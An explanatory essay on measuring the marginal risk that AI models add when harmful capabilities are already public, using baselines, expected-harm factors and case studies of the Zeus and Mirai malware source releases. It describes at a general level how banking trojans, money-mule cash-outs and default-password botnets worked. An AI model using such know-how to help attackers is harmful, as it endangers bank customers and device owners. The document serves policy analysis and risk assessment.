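# The marginal risk of AI assistance when harmful capabilities are already public

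## What marginal risk measures and against which baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world without the model or a world with only other models. Absolute risk is the total risk once the model is available.

The distinction matters because much of what an AI model could tell a would-be attacker is public already. Suppose a chatbot helps somebody write a fraudulent email. The chatbot has contributed to a fraud, but if the same person would otherwise have copied an equally good email from a website, the fraud would have happened anyway and the chatbot has added nothing to it. AI companies reason in this way when they decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. (Safeguards are refusals, monitoring, access limits and other measures that make misuse harder.)

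The marginal figure is also more practical to use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. Comparing two situations can still be informative when both absolute risks are uncertain. Such comparisons are already used in nuclear energy and transport.

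### Expected harm with the model and without it

Safety engineers think of risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Expected harm expresses both as one number by averaging the harm over all the ways a year could turn out, each weighted by its probability. Marginal risk is the expected harm with AI assistance minus the expected harm without it.

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm at the baseline

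*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes the same approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons, separately estimating the harm that would occur without AI and the harm that AI adds.

Expected harm breaks down further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work from the organisation SaferAI, use four factors for deliberate misuse:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

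A model can affect any of the four factors. It may draw in people who would never have tried, let the same people try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or put more valuable targets within reach. Because the factors multiply, a 20% rise in each roughly doubles the total.

Researchers often measure uplift, which is the improvement in a person's ability to do a task when given the model. They recruit the participants and assign them the task, so an uplift trial mainly measures the model's effect on the chance of success. It can't show how many people outside the trial would attempt the task, or how often. A finding of no uplift therefore doesn't rule out that the model increases the number of attempts.

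Murray and colleagues take their baseline numbers from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, then have a specialist check them. To test whether the checking worked, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. Because the test used a single reviewer in a field with plenty of recorded incidents, it provides little evidence about domains where attacks are very rare.

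In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that current AI raised total risk in seven, with all four factors contributing. The estimates are uncertain. Nine human experts worked through one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the uplift figures at scale. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the formula is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

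### A thousand people and two equal models

In a hypothetical case, a thousand people each try once a year to carry out some harmful task, and every success does the same damage. If 50 succeed with public tools and 80 succeed with a new model, the chance of success rises from 5% to 8%. The model's marginal risk is the 30 additional successes a year, while the absolute risk is all 80.

This is a 60% increase, but percentages are misleading here. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk as an amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

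Now let a second developer have an equally capable model, and assume that using both is no better than using one.

| Models available | People who succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Model A only | 80 |
| Model B only | 80 |
| Both | 80 |

Once either model is out, releasing the other adds nothing, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Yet withholding both models would prevent 30 successes a year. The subtraction gives the right answer for a company that cannot influence the other, but not for a government or for two companies that can reach an agreement, since they can choose between the first row and the last.

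Courts have dealt with cases in which no single party's contribution was necessary for the harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at their mine, but some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and dismisses the whole concept as an excuse for building dangerous systems because other people are building them too. It compares this to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. But two careless laboratories have separate accidents, so the second one raises the monthly chance from 1% to 1.99%, and its marginal risk is almost the full 1%. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that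 escape human control, where a second risky model could double the probability. Marginal risk can serve as that excuse only where harms overlap, as they do for the models in the table, where the same 30 people would succeed with either model.

### The choice of baseline

The table above contains two baselines, and there are more. Suppose six models are released one after another, and each lets five more of the thousand people succeed, so successes rise from 50 to 80. How much risk does the sixth model add?

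| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Marginal risk of the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 30 |
| Internet search | 50 | 30 |
| Models of a past date (here, the first two) | 60 | 20 |
| The developer's previous model (here, the fourth) | 70 | 10 |
| Competitors' models (here, including the fifth) | 75 | 5 |

Every row uses the same model, but the marginal risk changes by a factor of six depending on the baseline. The "no AI" and "internet search" baselines give the same result here because the public tools in this invented example are the ones a search would find. In practice, researchers use past incidents to reconstruct a world without AI, and they test against internet search by comparing what a model provides with what people can find on the web.

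Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers' published safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They warn that post-AI baselines can hide the kind of accumulation shown in the table, where each of the six models adds only five successes to what the earlier ones made possible. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise total harm by 60%. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

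*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk, though it grants that comparing a new language model with others can be informative. The paper is especially firm about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It says a developer should not justify releasing one on the grounds that it adds only a little risk over the previous release.

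So why would anyone use a baseline that moves? The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives the case against a fixed one. A developer that holds to the standards of 2023 may fall behind competitors that don't, without making the public any safer. Threats also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and a fixed baseline takes no account of that. The Forum concedes the drawback, which it calls "risk creep", and leaves the question open. (It reserves the word "marginal" for the moving baseline. Williams and colleagues, like Alaga and Chen, use it for both.)

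The baseline could also include competitors' future models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this leads every company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. Several companies' policies already allow them to relax safeguards after a competitor's release.

The two groups of baselines address different questions, and much of the disagreement comes from using the answer to one as the answer to both. A pre-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, while a baseline of current models shows how much one more release would change it, given that the others will stay available. A developer could publish both figures, but if it publishes only the second, the public learns nothing from it about AI's total effect on the danger.

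### Published somewhere and usable by this person

Every baseline includes a judgement about what people could do without the model. Counterfactual availability is the usual term for how easily the same person could get equivalent help elsewhere if the developer withheld the model. It is a matter of degree and depends on more than whether the information is online.

Publishing malware or exploits does not turn every reader into an attacker. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's devices. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw in a program to do something its owner never allowed. Working exploits and malware source code, the human-readable text that a programmer can study and change, have become free to download many times. For example, the source code of the banking malware Zeus leaked in 2011.

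A person has to do at least four things before they can use a published file. They have to find it, which means knowing that it exists and what to search for. They have to understand it. They have to adapt it, since published code was written for someone else's purpose and often for a version of the target that no longer exists. They also have to decide whether to trust it, because free criminal software may not work or may attack the person who runs it.

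A language model can reduce all four kinds of effort even if it contains no secret information. It can answer a badly worded question, explain an unfamiliar passage, rewrite something for a new setting and assess whether a file looks sound. This help matters to someone who would otherwise have given up at the second step, even though the information was all public. It may add almost nothing for a professional who already does these things without difficulty.

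Making information easier to obtain matters only to the extent that difficulty obtaining it holds people back. If the scarcest input is instead money, laboratory skill or a way to cash out stolen funds, the number of successes will stay about the same. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) raises this possibility for biological attacks, where access to information may not be a major barrier and interventions at later stages may be more effective.

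The same reasoning applies to a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before an equally capable model elsewhere really reduces the marginal risk to zero:

- Bad actors know about the other model and what it can do, which is questionable, since its dangerous capabilities may not be public knowledge.
- They can switch to it with little trouble. Usually they can, but moving from a hosted service to a model that they must run themselves may be hard.
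- The two models are no more useful together than one is alone. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

The invented example shows how much the first two can matter. Suppose model B is available, but 400 of the thousand people have never heard of it or can't get it to run. Those 400 succeed at the 5% rate and the other 600 at the 8% rate, which makes 68 successes. Model A then arrives as a well-known, convenient product, everybody uses it, and successes rise to 80. Model A has added 12 successes, even though an equally capable model was already free to download.

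### The framework of Kapoor and Bommasani

Most writing on marginal risk in AI goes back to a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors. It covers open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once released and whose use they cannot monitor. People on both sides of the debate over these models were citing studies that measured different things. The paper offers six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse, adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

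1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk, before open models enter the picture.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters, for instance) and legal.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. Some models only duplicate what Wikipedia provides, or produce attacks that present defences already stop. Others make a new harm possible or swamp the people who deal with an old one. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst has to examine how well that model's safeguards work and may not simply assume that they do.
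5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defences adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and got opposite results. One was the automated search for security flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers had used free tools for this for years, defenders used them too, and there was no known evidence of malicious users succeeding at it with open models. They made that judgment in February 2024, on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not upset the balance. SaferAI later estimated added risk in seven of nine cyber scenarios, covering a wider range of attacks and much stronger models, so the 2024 judgment can't be treated as current.

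Their other case was sexual imagery of real people, altered without their consent. Photoshop had also made this possible long before, but open image models let people with no skill do it on an ordinary phone or laptop, and users could easily remove the restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no good defence. The added harm came from making something already possible much easier to do.

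They then held seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. By their scoring, four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk at all and two gave some. The gaps were specific:

- A study of spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient) showed that language models could write the messages cheaply, without testing whether the messages would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.
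- A study of disinformation counted the savings on writing and left out the cost of distribution, which is probably larger.
- A study of pandemic pathogens did not compare the model's answers with what is on the internet, or ask how someone might proceed without a model.
- A discussion of malware did not say how common such attacks already were.

Only one study, on computer-generated child abuse imagery, covered all six steps. It started from a measurement that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined, and it traced most of the generated images to one family of open models.

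Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. A blank at the fourth step means that a measurement is missing, so the study cannot show by itself whether open models increase the risk. People who cite the paper as proof that open models are harmless have mistaken the missing measurement for a finding of no added risk.

Readers fairly asked how the phishing entry could count a paper on cheaper phishing as no evidence. The reply was that a closed model might do no better at preventing phishing, because the text of such an email is innocuous and the harmful part is a link or attachment that the model never processes. One reader answered that a company running a closed service also has the account details and the whole pattern of requests. That seems right, so the difference between open and closed models depends on how well companies use this information.

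Some readers also took "marginal" to mean "small", and objected that a firm that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief would disagree. Kapoor and his co-authors answered that they meant the risk of open models compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet. They had not said the risk was low, and they agreed that it needed assessing in advance. A marginal risk can be enormous, and they had concluded that it was considerable in the imagery case.

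The framework has three acknowledged limits. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can also show that several companies would need to act together, but it gives them no way to do so, as in the example of models A and B above.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and with other models. Even a good comparison made on the day of release can go out of date, because users can later retrain an open-weight model in ways that weaken its protections.

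## The Zeus leak of 2011 and the steady number of attacks

In May 2011 the complete source code of Zeus, then one of the most widespread programs for stealing from online bank accounts, became free to download. Criminals had been paying thousands of dollars for the program. Several security experts predicted more attacks, but three years later researchers at Delft University of Technology published data that did not support the prediction.

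### What Zeus did and what it cost

Zeus appeared in 2007 and infected Windows computers. It attached itself to the victim's web browser, recorded passwords and other typed text, and sent them to whoever controlled it. It could also alter a bank's web page on the victim's screen, for example by adding a request for a PIN to the login page or showing a false account balance to hide a theft.

Criminals bought Zeus as a kit that produced customised copies of the malware and included a control panel for running a botnet, a group of infected devices under one operator. The buyer still had to infect victims' devices, sometimes by paying another criminal to do it, and needed a configuration file that listed the websites to watch and contained the code that altered each bank's pages.

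Reported prices for Zeus vary widely. According to journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security (2011), a new copy with every feature cost $10,000 or more in 2010. eWeek reported about $5,000, and SC Media's *Zeus source code open for inspection, use* cited an estimate of $700 to $1,500 from the security firm McAfee. Older versions were free. *Configuring Zeus* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2017) compares this to legitimate companies giving away a basic product to attract buyers for the better one.

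### The leak and the forecasts

In late 2010, word spread on crime forums that the author of Zeus was retiring and had given the source code to the maker of a rival kit, SpyEye. By February 2011, a third party also seemed to be selling the code, according to Krebs on Security's *ZeuS Source Code for Sale. Got $100,000?* (2011). The asking price reportedly fell from $100,000 to $5,000 within a few weeks (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zeus source code*). In May, Peter Kruse of the Danish firm CSIS Security found the whole package on several underground forums and confirmed that it worked.

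*Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (The Hacker News, 2011) reproduced a statement from Kruse's firm warning that Zeus could now become an even bigger threat. A researcher at Blue Coat Systems told eWeek that the volume of threats would probably increase because less experienced criminals now had good malware. Another researcher, at ESET, said that any junior programmer could copy parts of Zeus into a different program. In terms of the four factors of expected harm, they expected more actors, and the copied code might also make other malware succeed more often.

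Krebs doubted it. Starting a Zeus botnet was "already ridiculously easy" before the leak, he wrote, because underground services would set one up for a novice at a fraction of the kit's price. Roman Hüssy, who ran a public tracker of Zeus control servers, told him he had seen no significant increase. Hüssy was speaking only days after the leak, so his observation is weak evidence, but Krebs's argument rests on what novices could do before the leak. If a novice could already rent a working botnet cheaply, free source code made less difference than the kit's price suggests. Krebs thought the danger came from advanced programmers, who could use the code to improve their own products.

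### What the Delft researchers counted

In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues (2014) studied configuration files that the Dutch security firm Fox-IT captured between January 2009 and March 2013. Fox-IT used honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract infection. It ran or imitated live copies of Zeus to download the criminals' instructions. The researchers could extract targets from 10,673 of the 144,625 files. The targets were 2,412 web domains in 92 countries. About three-quarters of the domains the researchers could classify belonged to financial companies.

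Counting the attackers was harder. Each Zeus botnet encrypted its communications with its own key, so the researchers treated every key as one botnet and counted 2,131 botnets. To change a key, an operator had to distribute a new version of the malware and move the control server, which typically happened after a takedown. The number of keys is therefore a reasonable measure of separate campaigns but a poor measure of how many people ran them, since one persistent criminal could show up as several botnets.

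The researchers then split the data at May 2011.

| Period | Length | Botnets seen only in this period | Botnets per month | Domains attacked only in this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 28 months | 1,334 | 48 | 786 |
| After the leak | 22 months | 712 | 32 | 519 |

The monthly rate of botnets fell by about a third after the leak. (The paper gives the second rate as 33, but 712 divided by 22 is 32.4.) Another 87 botnets were active in both periods, and adding them to each row gives a similar fall, from 51 a month to 36. The domain column is less informative because it leaves out 949 domains that were attacked both before and after the leak.

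The number of domains the botnets attacked each month is a better guide to the number of targets. It averaged 601 over the four years, with a standard deviation of 172, and the researchers report a ceiling that held after the leak. Individual months differed a good deal, so "steady" here means that there was no lasting growth. The number of botnets active at once varied even more. The same team's presentation *Online Banking Fraud* gives a monthly average of 81, a standard deviation of 44 and a maximum of 201.

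The criminals still had banks left to attack. Only 175 of the roughly 6,500 financial institutions in the United States appear in the data, although those 175 include nearly all of the largest.

The study measures attack volume by campaigns and targets, which indicate harm only indirectly. A domain in a configuration file is a website that somebody intended to attack, and the files do not record how many computers each botnet infected or how much money it stole.

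### New programs, familiar targets

The variety of attacks did change after the leak, though not in every respect. Variety here means the number of distinct versions, operators, methods and kinds of target.

The targeted countries changed, but their number didn't grow much. Seventeen countries appear as targets only in 2012, and attacks stopped that year in 18 previously targeted countries. On average, 119 of the domains attacked each month were new, and about half of all domains in the study were attacked for four weeks or less. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues interpret this as trial and error by a limited number of criminals, who tried new banks and gave up on those that didn't pay.

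The code for altering bank pages hardly changed. The researchers compared successive pieces of code aimed at the same web address, using a score that rises when two texts contain the same words in similar proportions. Average similarity was above 90%, and it reached 97% when the same botnet attacked the same address again. Criminals used 43% of the pieces more than a thousand times. Reuse was heavy both before and after the leak, so the free source code doesn't seem to have led to much new work on how to attack particular banks.

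The malware itself was a different matter. Programmers soon turned the leaked code into new products:

- Ice IX, a modified Zeus, was on sale for $1,800 by August 2011, according to Krebs on Security.
- Citadel added features such as video recording of the victim's screen. Its makers ran a members' forum where customers could suggest improvements and vote on them.
- Gameover Zeus appeared in July 2011. It had no central control server, which made it harder to shut down, and a small group kept it to themselves and a few clients.
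- Ramnit was an existing worm that gained Zeus's ability to alter web pages. It had accounted for 17.3% of all the malicious software that the security firm Symantec detected in July 2011.
- KINS combined Zeus with parts of other programs, including Carberp, whose source code had also leaked. MalwareTech's *KINS Source Code Leaked* (2013) dismissed it as "just a Zeus modification" when its own code became public.

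The security company Dell SecureWorks (2014) reviewed the banking malware of 2013 and found Zeus features in nearly every program. Amit Klein of the security firm Trusteer had warned in 2011, in Rashid's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features In The Wild*, that banks used to face a limited number of malware platforms but attacks could now come from virtually any malicious program. Krebs had correctly predicted that the leak would help people who could already write malware more than those who couldn't.

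### Why free malware did not mean more thefts

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues conclude that something other than malware was limiting the number of attacks. Their main candidate is the recruitment of money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on. Many mules believe they have found a job processing payments from home.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, use American consumer law to explain why a thief who has the victim's password still needs somebody else. Banks must reimburse customers for nearly all of an unauthorised electronic transfer. If a customer could make an irreversible and untraceable transfer with only a password, any customer could send money to their own secret account, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks therefore make sure that they can reverse transfers made with only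 a password, including a thief's.

Thieves get round this by using a mule. Suppose the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who withdraws the money, keeps $900 and wires the other $8,100 abroad. Wiring cash requires a signature, and the transfer can't be reversed. When the victim complains, the bank restores the victim's $9,000 and takes it back from the mule's account. The thief has gained $8,100, and the mule owes $8,100.

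Most mules handle a single transfer, so almost every theft needs a new one. Florêncio and Herley, who work at Microsoft Research, compare this with the supply of passwords. Researchers watching one botnet, Torpig, had seen it collect 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At that rate its operators would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. The network company Cisco estimated that stolen passwords might outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. Prices suggest a similar imbalance. Sellers offered bank logins for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts, which makes sense only if emptying the account is the difficult part. (These are asking prices, and nobody had observed an actual sale.)

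By the same figures, one mule was worth a little under $10,000 to a gang, so even the most expensive version of Zeus cost about as much as one or two successful transfers brought in. The leak saved criminals that one-time expense, but they still needed another mule for the next theft.

One bank had built its defence around this shortage. Its security architect told the Delft researchers that when the bank detected a fraudulent transfer, it let it continue until it had identified the mule, then intervened. The attackers lost a mule each time without learning their chances of success.

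The mule explanation is an inference. The configuration files contain no information about mules, and the researchers mention other possible limits, such as the need to take over a banking session while the victim is logged in. They add in their presentation that Zeus users were competing for the same victims and mules, which made the business less attractive to newcomers. Florêncio and Herley discuss only American consumers, but many of the banks in the Delft data were European, and European transfers often went through too quickly for a bank to stop. The data are stronger evidence that the supply of malware was not what limited attacks than that the supply of mules was.

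The argument also applies to attacks without mules. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users come to no harm in a given year when so many have poor security. Their answer is that an attack on a large population has to make money on average. Some people use their dog's name as a password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. In symbols:

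expected profit = people attacked × (share who yield money × gain from each − cost per person) − cost of the software

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each name costs 10 cents to find and one person in 10,000 has an account worth $500 to the thief. Attacking a million people costs $100,000, plus $10,000 for the software, and brings in $50,000. Free software reduces the loss from $60,000 to $50,000, but the attack still isn't worth attempting.

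Thieves can also find ways around a bottleneck. By April 2012 they were increasingly sending stolen money to prepaid debit cards, which Krebs on Security (2012) described as an apparent attempt to avoid relying on mules. Had this worked on a large scale, the supply of free malware would have mattered more. AI help with writing malware might therefore add few bank thefts, while help with recruiting mules could add many. Some attacks need no mules, such as those that knocked websites offline after the Mirai botnet's code was released in 2016.

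### The know-how missing from the source code

A beginner with the source code also had plenty to learn. The Delft researchers suspected from the repetition that criminals were sharing, selling or stealing configuration files. Hutchings and Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, looked for direct evidence in messages from about 120 underground forums that the police had seized or that had leaked. They found 65 relevant messages on nine of the forums, dating from 2008 to 2012.

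All three practices occurred, along with barter. In 2008 somebody who had Zeus but no configuration file asked for one and received a list covering 162 targets the same day. A seller in 2009 included a configuration file in a package priced at €3,500. Another user asked how to decrypt a file and got an angry reply about stealing from one's own people. Security researchers had released a decryption tool the month before, and somebody posted a link to it a few days after the question. One helper complained that he had set up another person's botnet and never received his share of the deal.

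Soon after the leak, a forum member wrote that he had been trying out the free code. His copy seemed to infect a computer, but the computer never showed up in his control panel, and he invited others to help him work out why. Around the same time, somebody advertised a ready-made Zeus service with hosting, configuration and a thousand infected computers for $250, plus $50 a month after the first month. A beginner with money to spend was better off with the service than with the free code.

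These messages show how criminals passed on knowledge, but not how often they did so. Skilled criminals may have kept away from such forums or used private channels, and some users deleted their questions once they had an answer. Even so, the forum member had the code but was stuck on adapting it, and a beginner today could ask a language model for help with that step.

### How far the steady count can be trusted

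The most serious doubt is whether the count captured attacks using the programs that grew out of the leak. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues state that only a small percentage of their files came from newer variants of Zeus, many of which became active during 2012. They also had to discard files they could not decrypt or whose format they did not recognise, and both Ice IX and Citadel had changed Zeus's file encryption. A criminal who switched from Zeus to Citadel could therefore drop out of the count while continuing the same attacks.

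At the earlier pace of 48 botnets a month, the Delft study would have found about 1,050 after the leak, roughly 340 more than it did. In 2013, Dell SecureWorks counted 542 encryption keys for Zeus and 403 for two of its derivatives (311 for Citadel and 92 for Ice IX). Only the first three months of that year fall within the Delft study, and the two teams collected their data differently, so the numbers can't simply be added. But the derivatives missing from the study could plausibly account for the whole decline.

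Citadel was widely used. In June 2013 Krebs on Security (2013) reported that Microsoft had taken legal action against more than 1,400 botnets built with it, freeing at least 1.25 million computers by a preliminary count. The Delft study found 2,131 botnets in over four years.

Some security firms did report a rise. Zeus reached second place among malware threats later in 2011, and both Fortinet and Trusteer blamed the leak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusteer says Zeus' arrival as number two malware threat...*. This need not contradict the Delft figures, because a few large botnets can infect more computers than many small ones, and a program also moves up a ranking when its competitors decline. Trusteer also had a commercial interest in the threat, since it made software to protect bank customers. Still, a count of infected computers measures harm more directly than a count of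 encryption keys, and the Delft study did not count infected computers.

All of the study's files came from one company, Fox-IT, whose honeypots were mostly in Europe. The researchers compared them with Hüssy's public tracker and found that Fox-IT had recorded about ten times as many addresses, including 450 of the tracker's 740, so it had evidently caught most of what others could see. Both sources may still have overlooked the more careful criminals, and the researchers acknowledge that their files may lean towards less competent ones.

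The study also has no control series, such as a count of botnets running unrelated banking malware over the same years. Without one, nobody can say what would have happened to Zeus if the code had stayed secret. Zeus's author had reportedly retired, the police had made arrests, and in October 2010 Microsoft had begun removing Zeus from infected computers, cleaning almost half a million in the first month. The number of active botnets fell over the period as a whole, and perhaps it would have fallen faster without the leak.

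May 2011 is also an imprecise starting point. A Trend Micro researcher told eWeek that the code had been circulating among various groups for more than a month, and the security firm Kaspersky believed that Ice IX had been in use since the beginning of the year, as Rashid reported. Any attacks that resulted from these earlier copies count as "before the leak" in the Delft table.

The Delft data leave out so many derivatives that they cannot show that attacks with Zeus-based malware held steady overall. They are evidence against the surge in ordinary Zeus botnets that the forecasts implied. Before the leak, a novice could already rent Zeus cheaply or get an older version free, so the leak tested what happens when cheap malware becomes free. The result is most relevant to AI models that duplicate help people can already get for little money, and much less relevant to a model that offers something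 they could not have bought at any price.

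## The Mirai release of 2016 and the spread of variants

On 30 September 2016, someone using the name Anna-senpai posted the source code of the Mirai malware on Hackforums, an English-language hacking forum. Mirai was about two months old and had already been used in one of the largest attacks on record. Within days, other people were running their own versions. The release therefore brought in new operators, which forecasters had wrongly expected the Zeus leak to do. It is less clear that the Mirai release added many infected devices.

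### What Mirai did and why its author gave it away

Mirai infected internet-connected devices such as security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. It scanned the internet for them and tried to log in with a short list of factory-default passwords. Each infected device then scanned for others to infect and, on command, joined distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to a website or server until it can't respond to its real users.

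According to Censys' 2026 review *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a firm that sold Minecraft servers protection against DDoS attacks and also launched such attacks. Dalton Norman helped them build the Mirai botnet. In September 2016, the botnet hit Brian Krebs's blog with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on the site.

Anna-senpai told the forum that he had made his money and that too many people were now watching this kind of botnet. He wrote that internet providers had been cleaning up since the attack on Krebs, and that the number of devices he could control had fallen from 380,000 to about 300,000. Krebs on Security (2016) suggested another motive, noting that malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close so that they aren't the only people found with it. Jha later pleaded guilty, and eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet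 Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks* reported that his plea agreement gave "plausible deniability" as the reason for the posting.

### How researchers followed the botnets

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) combined several kinds of data covering August 2016 to February 2017.

Researchers counted infected devices by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Mirai scanned at random, so its probes regularly reached these addresses, and a quirk in its code made them recognisable. The researchers recorded 116.2 billion matching probes over the whole period, whereas chance alone would have produced about 86. The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but home devices often change address, so the researchers counted only the devices scanning at the start of each hour, a number that never went much above 600,000.

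"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" tracked changes in the malware using 1,028 distinct program files from honeypots and from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. Only 24 files had reached VirusTotal before the release. That number isn't directly comparable with the full total, because the honeypots began collecting in November, but VirusTotal alone supplied 594 files by the end of January. If the early 24 are among them, uploads rose from about 13 a month before the release to about 140 a month after it. This rise overstates the number of new variants, because one version of the code produces a separate file for each type of processor, and people were looking harder for Mirai after the attack on Krebs.

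The files contained the names of the control servers that infected devices reported to. Antonakakis and colleagues traced which servers shared names and addresses and found 33 clusters with no overlap, which suggested separate operators. Bursztein, a co-author of the study, adds in the retrospective *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that there were fewer operators than clusters. For instance, three clusters had attacked the same Minecraft servers and probably belonged to the same people.

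The internet company Akamai ran software that posed as an infected device and recorded the attack commands sent to it. It received 64,000 commands between late September and February. Many were repeats, and the researchers reduced them to 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. The recording started only three days before the release, so it can't show whether attacks became more frequent afterwards.

### The original botnet loses its lead

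An infected device has to look up the address of its control server, so Antonakakis and colleagues compared the clusters by counting these lookups at one large American internet provider. The count is a rough guide, since most infected devices were outside the United States.

| Cluster | Most lookups in one day | Known activity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Attacked Dyn and gaming services |
| 1 (the original) | 58,335 | Attacked Krebs on Security and the hosting company OVH |
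| 2 | 36,378 | Attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecoms company |
| 13 | 9,657 | None recorded |
| 7 | 9,467 | Sought out routers with a newly exploited flaw |

Cluster 1 led until early October, when clusters 2 and 6 overtook it. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, cluster 6 attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and many other sites became hard to reach. The attacker was probably targeting Sony's PlayStation network, which used Dyn's servers, and disrupted the other sites by accident. About 71% of the IP addresses used in the attack matched devices running Mirai's scans, so other machines may also have taken part.

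The FBI does not believe that Mirai's authors attacked Dyn, according to ITPro's *Mirai*. If that is right, someone else used the program to cause one of the most disruptive attacks of the period. The files from cluster 6 showed no sign of development over time. Cluster 23, whose operator kept adding passwords, ranked only 19th of the 33 clusters by lookups. An operator evidently didn't need to improve the published code much to do serious damage with it.

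This is the best evidence that the release added harm, though the attacker might have succeeded without it. Mirai's creators had been selling attacks before they published the code, and a rival malware family, Bashlite, already controlled nearly a million devices by one estimate. Somebody with a grudge against a gaming company could have paid for an attack. The release made more difference to people who wanted their own botnet.

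### Level 3's count of 493,000

A second set of figures seems to show a much faster rise. Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the large network operator Level 3, published them in *How the Grinch Stole IoT* (2016). The team had identified about 213,000 infected devices before the release and another 280,000 in new Mirai botnets by mid-October, for a total of 493,000. Threatpost reported that the number of compromised devices had more than doubled.

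But this was a running total of devices identified so far, and the hourly count by Antonakakis and colleagues showed no such doubling. Both can be right, because a running total can keep rising while the number of devices infected at any moment stays the same. Restarting a device removes Mirai, and another operator may then infect it or a different device nearby.

The timing also makes the increase look less sudden. Level 3 discovered Mirai's control servers in mid-September, so it found the first 213,000 devices in roughly two weeks and the next 280,000 in a little over two weeks. Because the first group included devices infected since August, new infections may have sped up, but the figures don't show by how much.

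Level 3 has stronger evidence about operators. It found four new sets of control servers between 2 and 5 October. One shared an address with the original botnet and might have been the same author moving to new servers. Another used an address that Level 3 had linked to Bashlite in August, so its operator may have been an existing criminal who switched programs. In that case, the number of Mirai operators grew without adding to the total number of attackers.

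### Three causes of the growth

Antonakakis and colleagues report that Mirai had between 200,000 and 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

Mirai's original authors were responsible for the first phase, before anyone else had the source code. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, and its authors were still improving it in September. They added passwords and made it remove competing malware from the devices it entered.

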